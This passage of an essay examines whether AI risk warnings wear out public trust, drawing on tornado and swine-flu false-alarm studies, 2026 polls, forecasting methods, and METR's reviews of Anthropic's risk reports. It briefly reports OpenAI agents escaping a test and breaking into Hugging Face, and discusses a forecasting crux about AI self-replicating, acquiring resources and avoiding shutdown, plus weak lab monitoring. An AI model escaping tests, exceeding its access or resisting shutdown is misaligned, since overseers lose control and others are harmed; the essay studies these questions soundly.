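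The calculation treated the forecaster's five warnings as unrelated. If all five followed from one theory, such as the belief that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, one mistake could make them fail together. In the extreme case, they count as a single failure, and the chance that she is reliable falls only to 45%.

How much a failed warning should count against the next one also depends on what the two have in common. A failed forecast by Herbert Simon should reduce our trust in Evan Hubinger only to the extent that Hubinger reasons as Simon did.

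### Which failed AI predictions count?

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, sorts its entries into artificial general intelligence, superintelligence, the Singularity, and jobs and society. Most of the older entries are predictions of machine abilities that did not arrive on time. The site applies deadlines strictly. It counts the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction of superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" as false since 2023, although Vinge wrote in the same essay that he would be surprised if it came after 2030.

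Some entries do bear on present warnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people warning that superhuman AI would kill everyone, guessed in 2001 that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. This is a good reason to discount any date he gives now, but a weaker reason to doubt his claim that such a machine would be hard to control, because that claim does not depend on the date. Geoffrey Hinton called his 2016 forecast about radiologists "completely obvious", so its failure counts heavily against his judgment of how fast AI replaces professionals. It counts less against his estimate of a 10% chance of extinction, which is much less confident and concerns a different question.

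Other failures are nearly irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous. Jones supports his charge that technology leaders cry wolf with Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse and Elon Musk's plan to put a man on Mars. These were sales promises, and they are good evidence against believing the next sales promise. Jones himself thinks AI that builds biological weapons or attacks infrastructure is a serious risk.

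The best-known warnings of 2023 set no date, so they have not failed. Nobody can credit them with preventing a disaster through a pause either, since no major company paused. People who discount warnings because earlier ones missed their dates should also discount the skeptics who dismissed AI's recent advances in mathematics as fantasy before they happened.

Some warnings that include a probability and a date will be tested sooner than others. If humanity hasn't died out by 2036, someone who now finds Hubinger's 10% and zero equally believable should still give Hubinger's figure a 47% chance of having been right. The AI Futures Project took a bigger risk of being proved wrong by forecasting that AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027. If it can't by January 2028, and nobody has deliberately slowed progress, the group's later dates will deserve less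 weight.

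## Do false alarms wear out public trust?

Bayes' rule shows how much a false alarm should reduce a person's trust, but few people do the calculation. Researchers studying how people actually react have mostly looked at weather warnings, because forecasters issue thousands a year and record which ones come true.

### Shocks, salt and tornadoes

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the classic experiments, described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and then made the same threat again. Their heart rates and sweating showed less fear the second time. He was measuring fear, though, and someone less frightened by a siren may still take shelter.

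*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants played officials who decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost much more. A computer program advised them, and participants whose program gave more false alarms followed its advice less often. The effect was modest, and slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions and made them more willing to take the advice.

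Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, adjusting for differences such as storm strength. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A false alarm ratio one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries. They also found that longer notice saved about as many lives as were lost because of false alarms, so forecasters couldn't reduce casualties just by issuing warnings more or less readily.

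Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed residents about how they responded to tornado warnings. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves, which fits the casualty figures. But residents' own estimates of how often warnings were false did not match their county's record and did not predict what they did, so it is unclear how the false alarms could have discouraged them. They may have learned to ignore sirens from their neighbors, or the counties may have differed in some other way the researchers did not measure.

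*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States that found no harm from false alarms. A county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took shelter. People who thought a larger share of warnings were false were more likely to take shelter. Perhaps people who pay close attention to warnings are more likely both to notice the false ones and to take shelter.

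Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people's impressions did roughly follow the local record of false alarms and of tornadoes that struck without warning. Those who perceived more of either trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to respond to warnings.

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, which can rise noticeably if even a few more people stay in their mobile homes. The surveys rely on what people remember doing or expect to do, and most people like to think they would act sensibly. A survey of one region may also include too few counties with unusually good or bad records to detect a modest effect. The casualty study measured a hard outcome over a long period, so false alarms probably do some damage. But many people still take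 shelter even though three in four warnings prove false, so the damage is much smaller than in the fable, where the villagers stop coming altogether.

### The pandemic that people remember as a false alarm

Forecasters' records and public memory can also differ on which warnings were false alarms. The World Health Organization declared a swine flu pandemic in June 2009. British planners published a worst case of 65,000 deaths, but fewer than 500 people in Britain had died by the following spring. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated fewer than a tenth of its people. In 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly complained of wasted money and unjustified fear.

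Yet the virus had spread around the world, as the officials said it would. *Estimated global mortality associated with the first 12 months of 2009 pandemic influenza A H1N1 virus circulation* (Dawood, Iuliano and colleagues, 2012) puts the deaths at about 284,000, some 15 times the laboratory-confirmed number. Most of the dead were under 65. So the officials were right about the spread but wrong about the severity in rich countries, and most people there remembered only the error.

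*Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions Relative to the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic in Switzerland* (Bangerter, Krings and colleagues, 2012) reports surveys of the same 602 Swiss people in the spring of 2009 and a year later. Their trust in almost every institution had declined, including medical organizations and the government. *Dramatic change in public attitudes towards vaccination during the 2009 influenza A(H1N1) pandemic in France* (Peretti-Watel, Verger and colleagues, 2013) reports that the share of French adults unfavorable to vaccination in general rose from about 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010.

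These changes are large, but neither study can show that the false alarm caused them. Many people in both countries feared unknown side effects from the new vaccine, which is a different complaint from having been alarmed needlessly. The damage was also not permanent, since the share of French adults unfavorable to vaccination had roughly halved by 2014.

Tornado warnings expire within the hour, and the swine flu alarm was over within about a year. The best-known AI warnings of 2023 set no date, so nobody can calculate a false alarm ratio for them. If they have worn out the public's trust, it is because people have come to perceive them as false.

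### What Americans say about AI

Pollsters questioned Americans about AI repeatedly in 2026, and the answers depended heavily on the wording. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) lists five polls on the pace of AI, by Fox News, CBS News with YouGov, Quinnipiac University, AP-NORC (the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago), and *The Economist* with YouGov. The table combines them with four questions about human extinction from YouGov (2026), the magazine The Argument, a Politico poll by the firm Public First, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

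| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | March 31–April 2 | 1,099 adult citizens | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% |
| The Argument | May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
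| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Companies should slow down or stop AI development | 55% |
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate safety | 77% |
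| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| *Economist*/YouGov | October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% |

The first four rows don't show that fear of extinction nearly tripled between June and September, because the polls asked different questions. The Argument asked whether extinction was *likely*, whereas Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned about something that could *potentially* threaten survival. A person who puts the chance at 5% could truthfully say no to the first and yes to the second. On the slowdown questions, Quinnipiac's options mentioned safety, which gave respondents a reason to want a delay, and CBS's did not.

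People also readily agree that humanity may be in danger. In an earlier YouGov poll on nine possible causes of extinction, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% thought the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God, and 25% of an alien invasion. The AI figure is more informative beside the others than alone. Familiarity with AI did not seem to calm people. Among those who often used AI tools, 63% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

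The public also worries more about people misusing AI than about the danger Coxon and Hubinger described. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Most people worry about both to some degree, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans fear AI models will act on their own to hurt people.

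### Whom do people trust?

A cry-wolf effect is a loss of trust in whoever gives the warning, but polls measure trust in several different things. In February 2026, 58% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI itself not much or not at all. Trust in AI also depends on the task. In YouGov's survey that spring, 47% trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, but only 23% to make ethical decisions.

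The leaders of AI companies do worse. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in them, and only 3% had a lot. But people can think an executive's fears are sincere and still not trust him to act on them. In a *Politico* poll taken less than two weeks earlier, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% called such statements marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

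AI companies, unlike tornado forecasters, are building the thing they warn about. Someone who distrusts a forecaster has a reason to worry less about the storm, but someone who distrusts an AI company may worry more about its technology. High concern and low trust can therefore go together, and a poll that finds less trust in company leaders does not show that their warnings have lost their effect. Quinnipiac's figure also does not show that false alarms caused the distrust, because people have many other reasons to distrust rich companies, including expected job losses.

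Scientists are the least studied. In a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* paper, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center compared how credible, prudent, unbiased, willing to correct mistakes, and beneficial people thought AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general were. AI scientists were rated worst, mainly because people doubted their prudence and thought their work was having unintended consequences. Opinions changed little between 2024 and 2025, but there was no major alarm in that period like those of 2023 and 2026. The center's later survey on AI, *AI Topline* (2026), finished in March 2026, so it cannot show the effect of September's warnings.

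Some people may also discount a warning because it comes from scientists, regardless of whether earlier warnings came true. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 found that Democrats and Republicans differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. AI itself was not a polarized issue, and 48.6% of the whole sample called it very or extremely risky for society.

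Politicians are poorly placed to fill the gap. Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 39% of respondents to the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than chose either one.

### Has fatigue set in?

If repeated alarms were tiring people out, concern should fall from one alarm to the next. Testing this requires asking the same question at different times, but Our World in Data points out that most surveys on AI give only a snapshot. The next table shows four series that did repeat a question.

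| Opinion | Share over time |
|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% in 2021; 52% in August 2023; 50% in June 2025; 52% in June 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% in April 2023; 36% in late 2024; 45% in spring 2026 |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs over ten years (Gallup) | 73% in 2025; 79% in 2026 |
| AI is moving too fast (*Economist*/YouGov) | 71% in May 2026; 71% in October 2026 |

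Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that Americans have grown more concerned over time, and Tangermann's *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* (2026) describes skepticism as skyrocketing. Both are right about the period since 2021, but nearly all of the increase came between late 2022 and August 2023, when ChatGPT arrived and the first extinction warnings made the news. The national figure hardly moved over the next three years. Among adults under 30 it kept rising, and in 2026 it passed half for the first time.

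The second series is the only one with a large dip. Its 2024 figure comes from a survey of 1,110 adults, described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, whose wording was almost the same as YouGov's. Concern fell ten points after 2023, but by the spring of 2026 it had climbed back nine, more than chance would easily produce with samples of this size. The recovery came before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation. This pattern looks more like the issue-attention cycle that Downs described, in which a subject drops out of the news and people think about it less, than like fatigue. People who had stopped believing the warnings would have been harder to win back.

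YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Fatigue should also have affected both groups, since they lived through the same warnings. The obvious explanation for the split is political. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, and Democrats made his resistance to regulating AI an issue in the midterm elections. Kahan's experiments on nanotechnology, in which people's values influenced whom they believed, would predict such a split. Conservatives may be resisting the alarm, but their concern has hardly fallen, as it would if they were tired of warnings.

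### What a poll before and after September can show

Answers to two poll questions asked in the same or nearly the same form before and after the warnings of September 2026 changed little. In the *Economist* polls, the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 71% in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and 71% in October, although the October sample included only registered voters. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from its poll of March 30. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported rising concern, based on a poll of September 18–21 in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

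People may have listened to Coxon even though both lines are flat. Quinnipiac's September poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points. The margin on the difference between two polls of that size is about 3.5 × √2, or 5 points, so they could easily miss a real shift of three or four points. Many people had also made up their minds already. Someone who thought in May that AI was moving too fast could only give the same answer in October, even if they had become more alarmed.

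A jump in the figures would have been just as hard to explain. Between March and late September, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Coxon resigned, Amodei called for a slower pace and an election campaign began. Polls taken before and after these events can't separate their effects. They also can't detect fatigue directly. Fatigue means a weaker reaction than people would have had without earlier alarms such as the 2023 letter, and no poll can measure that hypothetical reaction.

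Other study designs would give better evidence. Interviewing the same people several times, as the Swiss researchers did, would show who changed their minds. If news breaks during a poll, analysts can compare people interviewed just before with those interviewed just after, which leaves little time for other events to interfere. An experiment could go further and remind some participants of past AI predictions that failed, then show everyone the same new warning. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments came close to this, but they tested whether a warning changes worries about other harms, not whether an old warning changes how people respond to a new one.

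The weather studies also measured whether people act, which the AI polls don't. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of voters in The Argument's poll thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of voters held the first view without ranking AI highly, only about 2% did both. That is about one in 13 of those who thought extinction was likely, hardly more than the share among all voters. The rest may be tired of the subject, doubt that a vote would help, or have more immediate worries, such as rent. Without an earlier poll that asked the same thing, we can't tell whether AI ever ranked higher.

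## What helps experts judge well through a cycle?

Experts can change how they form and state their judgments, even though they can't control whether the public believes them. Several practices might keep those judgments steady while opinion swings. Large experiments support a few of these practices, and only plausible arguments support the rest.

### Forecasts that someone can score

Nobody can score a forecast unless it has a date, a probability and a rule for what counts as the event. The best evidence that keeping score helps comes from forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers answered questions about world politics and saw their scores. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues found that about an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by roughly a tenth, and that grouping the most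 accurate people in teams improved it further.

Most of those questions had answers within a year, so people could learn from their mistakes. Experts on AI risk have much less chance to do so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls the field's forecasting infrastructure immature, partly because few of its forecasts have come due. Scoring can therefore test experts' forecasts of the next two years of AI progress, but it can't yet show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

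The Brier score rewards an honest answer to each question, but an expert can still choose to answer only the easy ones. Tournaments avoid this problem because the organizers choose the questions. Many experts score only predictions they chose themselves, so they may look like better forecasters than they are.

### Averages and trend lines

Averaging several people's forecasts improves accuracy for a reason that can be written as an equation. If the forecasts are p₁, p₂ and so on, their average is m, and the outcome o is 1 or 0, then:

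(m − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²

The left side is the Brier score of the average forecast. The last term measures how much the forecasters disagree. Since it can't be negative, the average forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average, and its advantage grows as they disagree more. Suppose three people give an event chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.16, which average 0.39, while the average forecast of 40% scores 0.36. The person who said 60% did better than the average forecast, but nobody knew beforehand that she would.

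Averaging forecasts can't remove an error that all the forecasters share. In the 2022 tournament, both specialists and superforecasters expected AI to improve too slowly, so averaging their forecasts could not have produced an accurate one. Averaging also helps less when the forecasters have been persuading one another.

A simple trend line is a useful check because it matched the best human forecasts in that tournament. An expert who departs from the trend should be able to say why. The hard part is choosing which trend to use. In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the software tasks AI could complete to lengthen from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. They would reach about 3.5 hours by then at the historical pace of one doubling every 210 days, and about 5.6 hours at Ryan Greenblatt's figure for 2025 of one doubling every 135 days. The panel's forecast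 was close to the old trend, which proved too slow, though the experts may not have had that trend in mind.

Extending a trend also fails when something new begins to drive the change, and many forecasters now expect AI systems that do AI research to drive AI progress. The method can't be used to estimate the risk of extinction, because there is no past trend to extend.

### Structured disagreement

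In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 with 22 people. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% among the skeptics, who were mostly superforecasters, and 20% among the concerned group, who were all specialists. After long discussion, neither group had moved much toward the other.

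The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it did or did not happen. One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet the organizers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

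An example with partly invented numbers shows why. Suppose a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.12% gives this event a 10% chance and would raise his estimate to 1% if it happened. His two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0.12%, so he would fall to about 0.02% if it did not. Either way, he would remain at least 19 percentage points below someone who puts the risk at 20%. OpenAI's agents did part of what the question describes when they escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, but they did not have to resist being shut down.

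The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about this century. The organizers also saw a difference in outlook, since the skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and wanted strong evidence for an exception.

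*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* divides the disagreement differently, into disputes over whether present methods can reach AGI, how fast society would adopt it, and how fast AGI's abilities would then grow. It recommends asking whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. Finding that out is a realistic aim for adversarial collaboration. In one small study from 2023, adversarial collaboration did better at locating the disagreement than at reducing it, though a single small study can't show that the method never changes minds.

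### Commitments tied to a measured capability

A company or government can decide in advance what it will do when AI reaches a given capability. The best-known example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which links capability thresholds to safeguards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests triggers for governments to reassess their plans, such as AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or AI that does more than half of AI research. If people decide beforehand what would worry them, a bad product launch or a frightening resignation should not change their answer.

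Such commitments depend on tests that can show when AI has reached the threshold. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Mythos 5 model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on its abilities. Anthropic's best task-based tests had also saturated by that summer, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. If every new model passes a test, the test can't show whether AI is nearing a threshold or has already passed it.

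Companies may then rely on opinion. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) objected in its review that the sample was small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on later evidence that included its own tests. A trigger based on such surveys could shift with staff mood.

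A measurement can also fall almost exactly on a threshold. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less certain and called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed was also uncertain. The main analysis gave 1.9 times the old rate, but other assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave values from 1.1 to 2.9.

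When the uncertainty is wide, honest people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company that would bear the consequences makes the first judgment. One remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, so that safeguards apply as soon as tests can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. A saturated test would then trigger the safeguards instead of delaying them. This would also cause more false alarms.

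Companies can also rewrite their own commitments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy's recent changes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the policy's third version abandons the company's promise to slow or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, which is a reasonable point because rules from 2023 may not suit the models of 2026. But a promise that a company can loosen constrains it least when keeping the promise becomes difficult.

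### Who gets to see the evidence

Good habits can't make up for missing evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behavior as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of safeguards or alignment training, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

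The reviewers based part of their judgment on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Because of these examples, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful outsider would have overrated it. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, although it did neither.

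METR had far more access for its next assessment. From mid-August to late October, it received internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed employees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, explain that the findings matter because most information about AI's risks had come from the companies themselves. They add that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though it accepts free use of their models.

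However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. Anyone who fears a race should take that reason seriously, but it was also convenient for a company about to go public. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. The forecasters who brought their dates forward that month had to take much of METR's estimate on trust.

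Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell rigorous evaluators from those a company hired for being friendly. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, admits that trade secrets make full openness impossible. METR's table of the evidence it could and could not discuss is a partial substitute. It shows readers where they are relying on METR, but doesn't help them judge whether METR is reliable.

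### AI systems as forecasters

Experts can now also consult AI forecasters. ForecastBench is an ongoing test that combines questions generated from data such as share prices with questions from prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which depend more on judgment.

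The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, also pointed out in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many questions favor whoever can process the most data, and that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually win by luck. Both are fair criticisms of the test. But the company also cited superforecasters' lead of almost 50% on market questions, and that lead disappeared within months. The median superforecaster had expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028.

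Alexander (2026) observes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters takes weeks and charges thousands of dollars, whereas an AI system can answer a new question at once and for less money. He adds that AI systems remain unproven on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now preparing a new test.

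Policymakers usually need to know what a decision would cause, which is harder still. If a bad economy helps the Democrats win, a crash may follow their victory without resulting from it, and no one can rerun the election to check. The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing, and see what difference it makes. It is an open question whether skill at predicting a game carries over to predicting governments.

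ForecastBench can rank an AI system 50 days after its makers submit it, but long-range forecasts can't be checked that quickly, and success there is weak evidence about forecasts for 2040. AI systems have also tended to underestimate AI, as people have. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so within months. If many experts start their forecasts from the output of the same few AI systems, they will share those systems' mistakes, and averaging their forecasts will help less.

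### Asking who gains

In *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy*, the science and technology scholars Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis (2025) argue that politicians, journalists and citizens should learn "hype literacy", the ability to recognize hype as a political tool. It involves asking who benefits from a promise, which companies and futures it favors, and whom it leaves out. Forecasters seldom ask these questions. *Can't stop the hype* (2025) sorts AI hype into five types and proposes six heuristics for identifying it.

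Asking who gains from a claim helps expose interests, but it is a poor way to test facts. Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis treat AGI as a fiction because people have repeatedly judged it unachievable through large language models, but those models have improved enormously since they wrote. A reader trained to ask only who gains could have dismissed forecasts that turned out to be right.

Even disclosing a financial interest can backfire. In an experiment published in 2005, the economist George Loewenstein and two colleagues had people estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close and were paid more if the estimates were high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. AI experts should still disclose their shares and funding, but audiences can't easily correct for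 the bias.

Technology assessment during development aims to influence a technology before its design is fixed. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why this is difficult: people can change a technology while it is new but can't foresee its effects, and by the time they see the effects it is hard to change. Arie Rip and other Dutch researchers responded with workshops in which developers, users and critics work through scenarios together. There is little evidence that such workshops improve forecasts. The nearest success in nanotechnology was the Royal Society's 2004 inquiry, whose mixed membership turned attention to nanoparticles four years before the mouse experiments. METR also assessed a technology during development in its weeks inside Anthropic, but it examined only what the models can do and did so without the users and critics Rip would have invited.

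### Can careful judgment come too late?

Someone who expects a catastrophe soon may object that these practices take time and produce hedged statements that prompt nobody to act. Some history supports this objection. Drew McDermott's measured warning in 1984 did not stop the boom in expert systems, whereas governments acted within months of the blunt statements of 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* acknowledges that officials have underused forecasts, and that events may overtake much of the preparation it recommends if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some company leaders expect.

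But a careful statement can still be alarming. Hubinger's estimate, which gives a probability and a deadline, is one example. Such an estimate can justify expensive precautions without exaggeration. In the experiment on salting roads, people who learned the probability of freezing were more willing to take the advice. Officials may ignore forecasts because a probability alone does not show what difference their decision would make. Experts can help by giving two probabilities, one with the proposed measure and one without it.

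The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA admitted that the size of the danger was unknown, and scientists still observed the pause it called for. Their field was small and had little money at stake. AI companies face much stronger pressure to continue, so they may not pause in response to a candid warning unless the law requires it.
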